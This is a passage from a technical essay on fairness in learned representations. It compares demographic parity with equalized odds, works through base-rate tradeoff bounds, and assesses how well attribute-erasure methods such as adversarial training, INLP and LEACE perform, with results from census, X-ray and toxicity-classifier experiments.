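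The difference matters when someone reuses an encoder. Madras and colleagues trained a neural network with a fairness penalty on its predictions, then trained new classifiers on its internal representations for other tasks. On average, these classifiers were about as unfair as classifiers built on a network trained without the penalty.

Marginal independence can also conflict with word invariance. In the "patient education" example, an encoder that ignores pronouns can achieve Z ⟂ A only by ignoring the whole biography, which leaves a classifier right 50% of the time. An encoder that reads the pronouns could output 1 for 500 randomly chosen women among the 800 whose biographies mention patient education, for all 200 men whose biographies mention it, and for 300 of the other men. Half of each group then gets a 1, so Z ⟂ A, and a classifier that predicts "nurse" for everyone with a 1 is right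 58% of the time. But this encoder treats biographies that differ only in their pronouns differently. Parikh and colleagues raise the same concern about medicine, where making the groups' distributions equal can mean treating similar patients from different groups differently.

### The cost when base rates differ

A group's base rate π is the share of its members whose true label is positive. Suppose it is 0.5 in group 0 and 0.2 in group 1. If a classifier accepts a share q of a group, its error rate e in that group is at least |q − π|, because every accepted person beyond the number of true positives is an error, and so is every missing one. Demographic parity requires the same q in both groups, so

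e₀ + e₁ ≥ |q − π₀| + |q − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁| = 0.3

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this bound for all classifiers that satisfy demographic parity, with or without a separate encoder. At least one group must have an error rate of 0.15 or more. The choice of q determines which group bears the cost, even for a classifier that knows everyone's true label:

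| Share accepted in both groups | Lowest error, group 0 | Lowest error, group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.30 |
| 35% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0 |

Dividing the errors equally does not produce equalized odds. When 35% of people are accepted, the best classifier rejects 15 of every 50 qualified people in group 0 and accepts 15 of every 80 unqualified people in group 1. The true positive rates are 70% for group 0 and 100% for group 1, and the false positive rates are 0% and 19%.

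The conflict between the two conditions is general. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). Each group's share of positive predictions is π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, and the difference between the groups is

q₀ − q₁ = (π₀ − π₁) × (TPR − FPR)

With a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.1 and the base rates above, the parity gap is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or TPR = FPR, and in the second case the classifier accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary bank. A third of its 6,000 experienced applicants and a tenth of its 2,000 young ones would repay a mortgage on time. A classifier that accepts 30% of the reliable and 30% of the unreliable applicants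 in each group satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds, but it predicts repayment no better than chance.

The same holds for representations. With a binary label, the distribution of a group's vectors is a mixture:

p(z | a) = πₐ p(z | Y = 1, a) + (1 − πₐ) p(z | Y = 0, a)

For a binary label Y, the distribution of Z in each group is a mixture of two components, the distributions of Z given Y = 0 and given Y = 1, weighted by how common each label is in that group. If Z ⟂ A | Y, the components are the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, Z ⟂ A then holds only when the two components are identical, in which case Z contains no information about the label. A representation that is informative about the label therefore cannot satisfy both Z ⟂ A and Z ⟂ A | Y when base rates differ.

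The bound is weaker if parity holds only approximately. Zhao and Gordon prove that the summed error is at least the difference in base rates minus the parity gap. They also trained classifiers to predict from census data whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. During training, a second network tried to guess gender from the representation, and the encoder learned to prevent it:

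| Weight of the gender penalty | Overall error | Summed error | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Most of the gap disappeared with little increase in error. The uncorrected classifier's summed error was already above 0.197, the difference in base rates, so the bound did not force it to rise. The bound matters most when a classifier would otherwise be accurate. The last increase in the penalty raised error much more and hardly changed the gap.

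*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) aims for equalized odds and equal error rates because a perfect classifier satisfies both even if base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon show that marginal independence can also bring the groups' error rates closer together, provided that the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. But if Z is independent of A and a single rule predicts everyone's label correctly from Z, the base rates must be equal. The benefit is therefore most certain when base rates are close to equal, which is also when parity reduces accuracy least. In the census experiment, the difference in error rates fell only from 0.115 to 0.106.

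### Experiments with tables and X-rays

Parikh and colleagues compared the two kinds of independence on seven tasks. Five used tables of data: American and Dutch census records, crime in American communities, credit in Taiwan, and reoffending. Two used chest X-rays to detect fluid in the lungs (edema) and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). The sensitive attribute was sex, race or a community's racial composition. None of the tasks involved text, so the effects may differ in size for sentence encoders, although the proofs still apply.

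To vary the base rates, the researchers used four versions of each tabular dataset: one with equal base rates, one with the natural rates, and two from which they removed 50% or 75% of the positive examples in the lower-rate group. For the X-rays, they removed half of the positive examples among women. They mainly used fair normalizing flows, a method that models each group's distribution and transforms the data so that the distributions match. After 1,800 training runs on tables and 60 on X-rays, they trained new probes on held-out data to measure how much information about the attribute remained.

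They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is chance level. With half of the positive examples removed from one group, the Dutch census data gave these results:

| Training | Task AUROC | Probe AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Towards Z ⟂ A | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
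| Towards Z ⟂ A given Y | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Aligning the groups' overall distributions almost eliminated the parity gap, but it made the equalized-odds gap six times as large and the predictions much less accurate. The removed examples do not fully explain this, since the equalized-odds gap was also large (0.27) with the natural base rates. Aligning the groups within each class slightly reduced the equalized-odds gap with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the parity gap remained, as it must for the predictions to stay useful.

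The equalized-odds gaps on all seven tasks were less uniform:

| Task | Ordinary | Z ⟂ A | Z ⟂ A given Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| American census | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Crime in communities | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Credit in Taiwan | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Reoffending | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Edema | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Marginal alignment increased the gap on four tasks and reduced it on the other three. The reductions are consistent with the theory, which rules out exact equalized odds but not an improvement on a model that was already unfair. On both X-ray tasks, a probe could predict the attribute almost perfectly from the ordinary model's representation (AUROC 0.98). Removing some of that information reduced both fairness gaps and lowered task AUROC by only 0.01. Class-conditional alignment had the smallest gap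 everywhere except in the crime data, where one group had fewer than 80 rows.

Class-conditional alignment also has drawbacks. On the Dutch data, it raised the difference between the groups in how often a positive prediction was correct from 0.27 to 0.34, though marginal alignment raised it further, to 0.63. It can also hide real differences within a class. If the sick patients in one group are more severely ill than those in the other, their vectors must still have the same distribution, so the same vector can stand for different degrees of illness. Among surgeons, it could hide a difference in experience or specialty.

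The two conditions also respond differently when base rates change. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal ones, without changing what the cases in each class and group looked like. With marginal alignment, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With class-conditional alignment, the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32, but the equalized-odds gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03. This difference follows from the mixture formula, because new base rates change the proportions of the mixture but not its components. An occupation classifier would therefore keep equalized odds if the share of women among surgeons changed, but not if female surgeons began to write differently about themselves.

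### One representation for several tasks

Developers often train a sentence encoder once and let other people use it on texts and tasks the developers have never seen. Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful representation can guarantee fairness in all these uses.

If a classifier doesn't give everyone the same prediction, it must be possible to find some members of one group who get a yes and some members of the other who get a no. In a population made up of only these people, the demographic parity gap is 1. Real populations are less extreme, but the applicants to two university programmes or two branches of a bank do differ, so independence in the encoder's training data is little evidence of independence in either group of applicants. Luo and colleagues' guarantee avoids this problem by assuming that the inputs and the attribute have the same joint distribution in every task.

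For equalized odds, even an unchanging population is not enough. Suppose the same biographies serve two tasks, such as identifying surgeons and identifying people who teach, and that the representation allows a perfect classifier for each. If every classifier on the representation satisfies equalized odds for both tasks, then the perfect surgeon classifier must satisfy it when someone uses it to predict who teaches, and the other way round. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the groups' base rates in the two tasks. The earlier formula for the parity gap gives

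d₁ = k d₂ and d₂ = k′ d₁

where k and k′ are the two classifiers' values of TPR − FPR on the task for which they were not designed. Neither can be larger than 1 or smaller than −1, and they reach these values only if the two tasks have identical or exactly opposite labels. Otherwise both differences must be zero. A single representation therefore cannot do all this for two different tasks unless women and men have equal base rates in both.

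The theorem rules out combining perfect accuracy with a guarantee for every classifier, but a shared representation can still reduce unfairness. Madras and colleagues trained an encoder on insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, with age (above or below 70) as the sensitive attribute. They froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on its output to predict claims for ten kinds of medical condition. The gaps between the age groups in true and false positive rates added up to 0.16 on average, down from 0.26 for classifiers trained on the original data. The sum fell on all ten tasks, but on one it was still 0.44.

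### Removing the attribute to improve accuracy

Some researchers use fair representation learning to make predictions more accurate for disadvantaged groups rather than to equalise rates. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, argue that this cannot work if the test data have the same distribution as the training data.

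Jones and colleagues divide the input into features caused by the condition to be predicted and features caused by the sensitive attribute. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the first would be the lesion and the second the colour of the surrounding skin. A method is "effective" if it removes information about the attribute that ordinary training would have kept, and "harmless" if the representation loses nothing that helps to predict the label in the test data. They assume that ordinary training keeps only useful information, so if a method is effective, the attribute's features must have been useful in the training data. If it is also harmless, those features must be useless in the test data. A method therefore cannot be both effective and harmless when the two datasets have the same distribution.

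The assumption is an idealisation. Parikh and colleagues found that class-conditional alignment removed some information about the attribute from ordinary models with little or no loss in performance, so those models had encoded more of it than their tasks required. Real training can therefore leave information about the attribute that can be removed harmlessly, even though an ideal learner would not.

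Jones and colleagues' experiments nevertheless agree with their theorem. They trained models 660 times on five collections of medical images, with eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. When the training and test data came from the same distribution, the fair method never clearly improved accuracy for either group and sometimes reduced it. They then biased one group's training data and tested the models on unbiased data. The method helped the disadvantaged group when the bias affected how its images looked and the images strongly revealed group membership. It helped little when the bias came from removing some of the group's cases or changing its labels. When group membership was hard to detect, the method made predictions much worse for both groups, perhaps because the features that reveal the group are then harder to separate from those that reveal the disease.

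Evidence from medical images cannot show whether text behaves the same way. If it did, biographies without names and pronouns would be a poor candidate for the method, because they reveal gender only weakly.

### Doubts about the recorded labels

The case against marginal independence assumes that the recorded labels are correct. Suppose the true base rate is 0.5 in both groups, but the records wrongly list 30% of group 1 as negative, so that its recorded rate is 0.2. A classifier that predicts every true label correctly satisfies demographic parity, but its error rate in group 1 is 0.3 when measured against the records. The bound still holds, but these errors are mistakes in the records.

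Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, introduced a distinction between the quality that matters for a decision, which nobody can observe directly, and what the data record about it. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, use this distinction to explain why people choose different fairness conditions. For example, a court may want to know who will commit another crime, but its data show only who was caught. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to be arrested for the same crime, so the records may overstate the difference in offending between the groups.

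Yeom and Tschantz propose that the groups' predictions should not differ more than the groups do in the underlying quality. Under the "We're All Equal" view, the groups do not differ in that quality, so their predictions must not differ either, which is demographic parity. Under the "What You See Is What You Get" view, the records are accurate, and equalized odds is enough. For yes-or-no predictions, this follows from the formula for the parity gap, because TPR − FPR is at most 1 in size and so the groups' prediction rates cannot differ by more than their base rates do. Yeom and Tschantz consider both views unrealistic and propose a family of intermediate conditions that depend on how biased one believes the records to be.

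Distrusting the data is not always a reason to prefer parity, however. If a dataset is missing many of one group's positive cases, even a flawless classifier will accept fewer members of that group in the dataset, and enforcing parity there makes the classifier worse. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) studies models of under-representation and biased labelling, and finds that requiring equal true positive rates can recover the best classifier under certain conditions, whereas demographic parity cannot. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) also prefers equalized odds, arguing that taking true labels into account safeguards fairness. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) recommends choosing a criterion based on the data, and using parity when reliable labels are hard to obtain.

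Marginal independence also has the practical advantage that training for it requires no task labels. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) describes a data producer who prepares a representation from only the inputs and the sensitive attribute, before anyone has chosen a task. The developers of a general-purpose sentence encoder likewise have no Y to condition on, so they cannot train for Z ⟂ A | Y. Whoever later builds a classifier on the encoder can at least compare the groups' base rates, which Bargh and colleagues recommend doing before relying on demographic parity.

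## Why removal of the attribute is usually incomplete

Some methods use texts labelled with the sensitive attribute A instead of a word list, and change the encoder or its vectors until A becomes hard to predict. This can address proxies that nobody thought to list, such as "patient education". But these methods make A hard to predict for one kind of classifier, and a different kind can often still recover it.

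### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the method of Zhao and Gordon's census experiment, in which the encoder learns to make a second classifier, the adversary, fail at predicting A. The adversary minimises its own loss L_A. The encoder minimises

L_Y − λ L_A

where L_Y is the loss on the actual task and λ sets the weight of the adversary.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether an attribute is gone from an encoder's vectors when the adversary fails to predict it. They trained encoders on tweets to predict either the sentiment of a deleted emoji or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The sensitive attribute was the race, gender or age of the tweet's author. The race labels came from an automatic method that uses location and wording, so they largely reflect dialect. Every combination of task label and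 group was equally common, so chance accuracy was 50%. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its vectors for the same tweets. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary.

| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary encoder | Attacker's accuracy, adversarially trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
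| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the first row, the attacker reached 56.0% accuracy even though the adversary's own accuracy was 49.0%, close to chance. The attacker's accuracy was higher, at 59.7%, on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training. The attacker is itself a classifier on the representation, so by the observer formula its 56.0% accuracy means a parity gap of 12 percentage points. The sentiment classifier's gap may be smaller, but the representation does not guarantee it.

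The difference probably arose because the adversary had to follow an encoder that kept changing, while the attacker could learn from a finished one. Attackers also recovered race, gender and age from the encoder's training tweets, so Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the explanation that the encoder had only memorised how to hide these attributes in those tweets. They found that tweets from which attackers consistently identified the author's race, such as "Naw im cool", contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers disagreed. Such words may have appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to adjust their vectors.

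Strengthening the adversary helped only partly. With five adversaries instead of one, the attacker's accuracy at predicting race from the sentiment encoder fell to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn the sentiment task. Setting λ to 5 also reduced sentiment accuracy to chance. When the researchers correlated race with sentiment in the training data, as sensitive attributes and labels often are in practice, the attacker's accuracy was 60.6% with one adversary and 58.6% with five.

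### Projection, one classifier at a time

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) leaves the encoder alone and edits its vectors. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict A from the vectors. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Subtract from each representation its component along w, as Sent-Debias does with its gender direction. The classifier's score is now the same for every text.
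3. Train a new linear classifier on the edited vectors and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

These directions come from labelled data instead of word pairs, and there are many more of them than in Sent-Debias. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues found that dozens to hundreds of directions in a set of word vectors carried information about gender. Removing only the direction from "he" to "she" therefore leaves most of them in place.

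"Null It Out" tested INLP on the vectors of the 7,500 most "male" and 7,500 most "female" words, as measured along the direction from "he" to "she". After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still correctly predicted the gender association of 85.0% of the words.

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, therefore use a small neural network in place of the linear classifier. Their method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), moves each vector towards the network's decision boundary, where the network gives both groups the same probability:

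z − f(z) ∇f(z) / ‖∇f(z)‖²

Here f(z) is the network's raw score, which is zero on the boundary, and ∇f(z) is the direction in which the score rises fastest. If the network is linear, this step is the same as the INLP step. If it is nonlinear, the direction differs from vector to vector, and because the boundary is curved, the step lands near the boundary but not necessarily on it. As in INLP, a new classifier is then trained to detect any remaining information about the attribute.

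Iskander and colleagues repeated the experiment on word vectors with two new classifiers, one linear and one nonlinear. They also tested a kernel method, which computes a fixed set of nonlinear features from each vector and applies linear erasure to those features.

| Method | Accuracy of linear classifier | Accuracy of nonlinear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% |
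| Kernel method | 60.0% | 96.2% |
| IGBP | 56.6% | 69.9% |

IGBP removed far more of the attribute than the other methods, even though the nonlinear classifier in this test was a support vector machine, a different type of model from the network used for erasure. Still, the classifier's 69.9% accuracy after IGBP is far above chance. Accuracy after INLP also differed between the two experiments, at 85.0% and 94.4%, which illustrates how much the measured remainder depends on the classifier used.

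### Equalising the means

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replace the repeated search with a formula. In their terms, a representation "linearly guards" A if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of A has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include the usual training losses, such as the log loss of logistic regression. They prove that a representation linearly guards A exactly when every group has the same mean vector.

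One direction of the proof uses the fact that, under a convex loss, a linear predictor does no better on the real vectors than it would if each vector were replaced by its group's mean. If the groups have the same mean, the replaced vectors are all identical, so the predictor can do no better than a constant.

It is therefore enough to make the means equal. Let m be the difference between the two groups' mean vectors, μ the mean of all vectors and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. For two groups, the LEACE formula comes to

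r(z) = z − m × [mᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)] / [mᵀ Σ⁻¹ m]

The fraction is on average exactly one larger in the first group than in the second, so subtracting that multiple of m cancels the difference between the group means. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear edit with this effect changes the vectors less in average squared distance. In a test of removing part-of-speech information (18 categories) from BERT's vectors, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 and still left some linear information.

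Belrose and colleagues also prove that equal means are equivalent to "statistical parity" for every linear classifier. They define statistical parity as equality of the groups' average scores. This does not guarantee demographic parity when a classifier makes decisions by comparing each score with a threshold, because groups with equal averages can have different shares above the threshold. For example, if women's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and men's with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, then 16% of the women and 31% of the men score above 1.

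### Two coordinates that hide the attribute

An extreme example shows how much can remain. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, in equal numbers, and let the representation combine the coin toss B from the example with graduation years with B xor A:

Z = (B, B xor A)

This gives the following distributions:

| Z | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0% | 50% |
| (0, 1) | 50% | 0% |
| (1, 0) | 50% | 0% |
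| (1, 1) | 0% | 50% |

Both groups have the mean (½, ½). Logistic regression trained to predict gender from Z outputs 50% for everyone, and LEACE leaves the vectors unchanged because there is no difference in means to remove. But the two coordinates together determine gender, since they differ for every woman and are equal for every man.

Suppose a linear classifier adds the two coordinates and gives a positive prediction if the sum exceeds ½. Every woman has a sum of 1 and gets a positive prediction. Half of the men have a sum of 2 and also get one, while the other half have a sum of 0 and do not. The average sum is 1 in both groups, as the theorem about scores requires, but the rate of positive predictions is 1 for women and 0.5 for men. Linear erasure therefore does not ensure demographic parity, even for a linear classifier.

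### Guarantees for two classes and for more

*Null It Out* argued that a final linear layer cannot use the attribute if its inputs are linearly guarded. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) found that this holds for yes-or-no predictions under certain assumptions, but fails when there are more than two classes.

The guarantee for two classes concerns models that compute a linear score and output one of two probabilities, δ or 1 − δ, depending on which side of a threshold the score falls. If no such model can extract more than a small amount ε of information about a two-valued attribute A from the representation Z, then none can extract more than ε from a linear classifier's yes-or-no prediction either. This is because guessing A from that prediction amounts to applying a threshold to a linear score of Z, which the assumption already covers.

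The two-coordinate example does not contradict this, because it violates the assumption. If yes means "woman" and no means "man", the classifier that adds the coordinates guesses gender correctly 75% of the time. Logistic regression does not find this rule because, despite its accuracy, the rule does not improve average log loss. Guarding against logistic regression, as LEACE does, is therefore weaker than guarding against every linear threshold.

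A second version of the guarantee uses accuracy. If the groups are equally large and no linear threshold guesses A with an accuracy above ½ + ε, then

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)| ≤ 2ε

for every linear yes-or-no classifier. (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell write 4ε because they add up the differences for both predictions.) This is the observer formula rearranged. In the example, no linear threshold can classify more than three of the four points correctly, so ε is 0.25 and the limit is 0.5, which the classifier reaches.

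With more classes, a classifier computes a linear score for each class and picks the class with the highest score, which makes its prediction nonlinear. In the example, a classifier with four classes can assign a different class to each of the four points, so its prediction identifies the point and therefore the gender. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove more generally that if linear boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain members of only one group, a classifier with enough classes can reveal A almost completely.

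They tested both results on BERT's vectors for the professional biographies, after removing gender with a linear method similar in effect to LEACE. Linear models could then guess gender at most two percentage points better than chance. Classifiers that distinguished between two occupations revealed little about gender. But when the researchers trained classifiers with four to eight classes to reveal gender, it could be recovered perfectly from the predicted classes. Those classes did not represent occupations, so an ordinary occupation classifier may reveal much less. However, the guarantee for two classes doesn't cover the full task, which has 28 occupations.

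### What a failed probe shows

As the guesses of race from census data showed, a failed probe is only weak evidence of independence. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much a probe can miss, using photographs of faces. They applied LEACE to the output of four image encoders, for 85 pairs of a task and an attribute to be removed, and then tried to recover the attribute:

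| Probe after LEACE | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to fit LEACE | exactly 0.5 |
| Linear, on new data | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Neural network, on new data | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The first result follows from the formula for any data, so it is not evidence about new images. The second shows that the means differed slightly outside the sample, and the third shows that most of the information survived. Results for word vectors after INLP follow the same pattern.

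Even for a single type of probe, a result near chance does not rule out a parity gap. With 10,000 balanced test cases, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so an accuracy of 50% is compatible with a parity gap of two points. Whether a result is near chance also depends on the measure. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell describe a probe that gives the correct group only slightly more than half of the probability. If it always gives 51%, it classifies every case correctly, but its log loss is 0.971 bits, barely below the 1 bit of a probe that ignores the representation.

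A probe can also fail overall but succeed among cases with the same label, which is what matters for equalized odds. He, Li and colleagues studied 19,237 chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, the best attack on the vectors reached only 0.804 overall, but an attacker still reached 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. A hospital that checked only the overall score might wrongly conclude that the vectors reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

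LEACE cannot be expected to prevent this, because the conflict between Z ⟂ A and Z ⟂ A | Y also exists for means. Suppose the groups have the same mean vector within each label, v₁ for positive cases and v₀ for negative ones. The difference between the groups' overall means is then

(π₁ − π₀) × (v₁ − v₀)

If the base rates π₁ and π₀ differ, this is zero only when v₁ = v₀, and then no difference in means is left for a linear classifier to use for the task. He, Li and colleagues therefore adapted LEACE to remove the difference between groups within each label instead. With an encoder built for chest X-rays, the AUROCs were:

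| | Unmodified | LEACE | LEACE within labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier for collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Attack on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The adapted method hid the tube about as well as the original and did much less damage to the diagnosis, but a nonlinear attack could still detect the tube after either version. A third method made the tube easier to detect, raising a neural network's AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on the encoder. This method subtracts the average difference between the groups from each vector. Part of that difference comes from the diagnosis, so subtracting it separates the groups among patients with the same diagnosis.

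### Nonlinear erasure and its limits

Recent methods try to remove every form of dependence. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) looks for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, and not only their means. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, instead minimise a measure of dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. It considers smooth functions of the representation and of the attribute, and adds up the squared covariances between them. In the two-coordinate example, the product

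(Z₁ − ½) × (Z₂ − ½)

is ¼ for every man and −¼ for every woman, so the measure detects a dependence that no linear function shows. With a suitable family of functions, it is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent.

Akbari and colleagues also explain that the earlier kernel methods failed because they compute nonlinear features and prevent only a linear classifier from using them, so a nonlinear classifier can still find patterns in the same features. In each round of their own method, Obliviator, an encoder learns to reduce its output's dependence on A while preserving its dependence on the original vectors and, if available, the task labels. A second step then makes the remaining useful information easier for the next encoder to find.

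On the professional biographies, the older nonlinear methods left women and men distinguishable within each occupation, while Obliviator made them overlap and kept the occupations separate. In all the experiments, it also preserved more task accuracy than the other methods at the same level of erasure, and it lost less accuracy with more capable language models. This is the strongest result so far for text, but the evidence is still only that classifiers failed to recover the attribute. Akbari and colleagues also have to estimate the measure of dependence from a sample, and they assume that any real dependence is smooth.

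Even perfect erasure has a price. Write Z₀ for the original representation and Z for the edited one. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that if Z contains no information about A, then

I(Z; Z₀) ≤ H(Z₀ | A)

where the right-hand side is the uncertainty about the original vector that remains once one knows the group. In the two-coordinate example, the original vector contains 2 bits of information, of which gender accounts for one. At most one bit can therefore survive. Keeping only the first coordinate, B, reaches this limit and removes gender completely.

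Keeping only the second coordinate, B xor A, also reaches the limit, and it too is independent of A. But if the label is B, the first coordinate predicts it perfectly and the second does no better than chance. The limit concerns only the amount of information, so a representation can reach it without keeping the information a task needs.

The paper also constructs edits that reach the limit when the groups' distributions have the same shape, meaning that relabelling the vectors can turn one distribution into another. The construction assumes a finite set of vectors, none of which occurs in more than one group. If the shapes differ, perfect erasure is still possible but loses more information. In tests with artificial data, INLP and LEACE preserved much of the original information but also left much of the attribute in place. Two earlier nonlinear methods removed the attribute and most of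 the other information with it. The new method removed the attribute completely and kept more of the other information. For real text, it has to estimate the distributions from a sample, so its guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are. On 3,072-dimensional embeddings of online comments, it left less information about religion than the other methods did.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can both prevent every possible classifier from recovering the attribute and preserve the rest of the information, unless we know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and removing it selectively would probably be at least as hard as breaking the encryption. Dropping a coordinate works in the example only because we know how the example was constructed.

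## What happened to predictions in experiments with debiased text models

In experiments, making a text classifier insensitive to sensitive words has sometimes widened the gaps between groups, sometimes narrowed them and sometimes left them unchanged. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and used convolutional networks (CNNs) or BERT and its relatives, so the size of the effects may differ in current models. The classifier studies from those years compared the groups' error rates, so they tested equalized odds, or one of its two conditions, rather than demographic parity.

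The studies also used several measures of bias that are easy to confuse. A swap gap is the average change in a prediction after swapping the listed words. An association score, such as SEAT, measures how closely a model links words for a group with other words, such as occupations. Leakage is a probe's accuracy at recovering the attribute from a representation. Only a group gap, the difference in error rates between two groups, measures how the predictions treat the groups.

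### Toxicity classifiers that ignore identity terms

Garg and colleagues ran the cleanest test, because blindness makes a classifier exactly invariant to the listed terms. They trained CNNs on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that human raters had labelled as toxic or non-toxic, using a list of 35 identity terms. They then tested the classifiers on comments from another forum, where identity terms are more common. A comment counted as mentioning a group if it contained the group's term. For each pair of terms, they computed the difference in true positive rates (the share of toxic comments the classifier flags) and in true negative rates (the share of harmless comments it leaves alone), then averaged these gaps over all pairs.

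| Method | Swap gap | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in true negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| Blindness | 0 | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.104 | 0.039 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.112 | 0.041 |

Making the classifier blind to the listed terms eliminated the swap gap. It also more than halved the gap between groups in true negative rates (the share of harmless comments correctly classified), but increased the gap in true positive rates (the share of abusive comments caught) by almost 40%. For comments with a listed term, a blind classifier can distinguish the groups only by the rest of the comment, so the remaining gaps must come from differences in that text or from sampling error.

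The least sensitive classifiers did not have the smallest group gaps. The sum of the two group gaps fell from 0.166 to 0.153 with blindness, but to 0.136 with the weakest logit pairing, which left half of the swap gap.

Overall performance hardly changed, and all the models had an AUROC between 0.962 and 0.964. But at the usual cut-off of 0.5, the methods that reduced the swap gap correctly classified more harmless comments and fewer toxic ones.

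Blindness does little for terms that are not on the list, so an incomplete list can preserve a difference between two groups' scores. The list included "Muslim" but not "Christian". The uncorrected model gave "Some people are Muslim" a toxicity score of 0.46 and "Some people are Christian" 0.04. With blindness, the scores were 0.61 and 0.16, so the difference grew slightly. The strongest logit pairing gave both sentences 0.14.

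### Swaps that should change the prediction

Word invariance itself causes some of the missed abuse. Garg and colleagues use the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for pairs like "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", which should get different predictions. The same applies to comments that invoke a stereotype that exists about one group but not another.

The researchers expected these pairs to be more common among toxic comments. Most substitutions will make a comment harmless if it is toxic only because it attacks a particular group, while most substitutions in a harmless comment will leave it harmless. Exceptions include a harmless comment about "black power" that becomes a comment about "white power".

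To find out how much this matters, the researchers compared the strongest logit-pairing model with the uncorrected model on toxic comments that contained identity terms. The logit-pairing model missed 83 comments that the uncorrected model had caught, and caught 20 that it had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83, about a third, had an asymmetric counterfactual, meaning that the identity term was part of what made the comment toxic. None of the 20 did.

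Such misses can widen the gap in true positive rates. If people use "gay" as an insult more often than "straight", a classifier that treats the two words alike will miss more of the abuse that contains "gay". The other 56 misses need a different explanation. The old model may have used identity terms as a general sign of toxicity, and removing that signal may have lowered the scores of comments near the cut-off.

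### Certified training on toxicity and occupation

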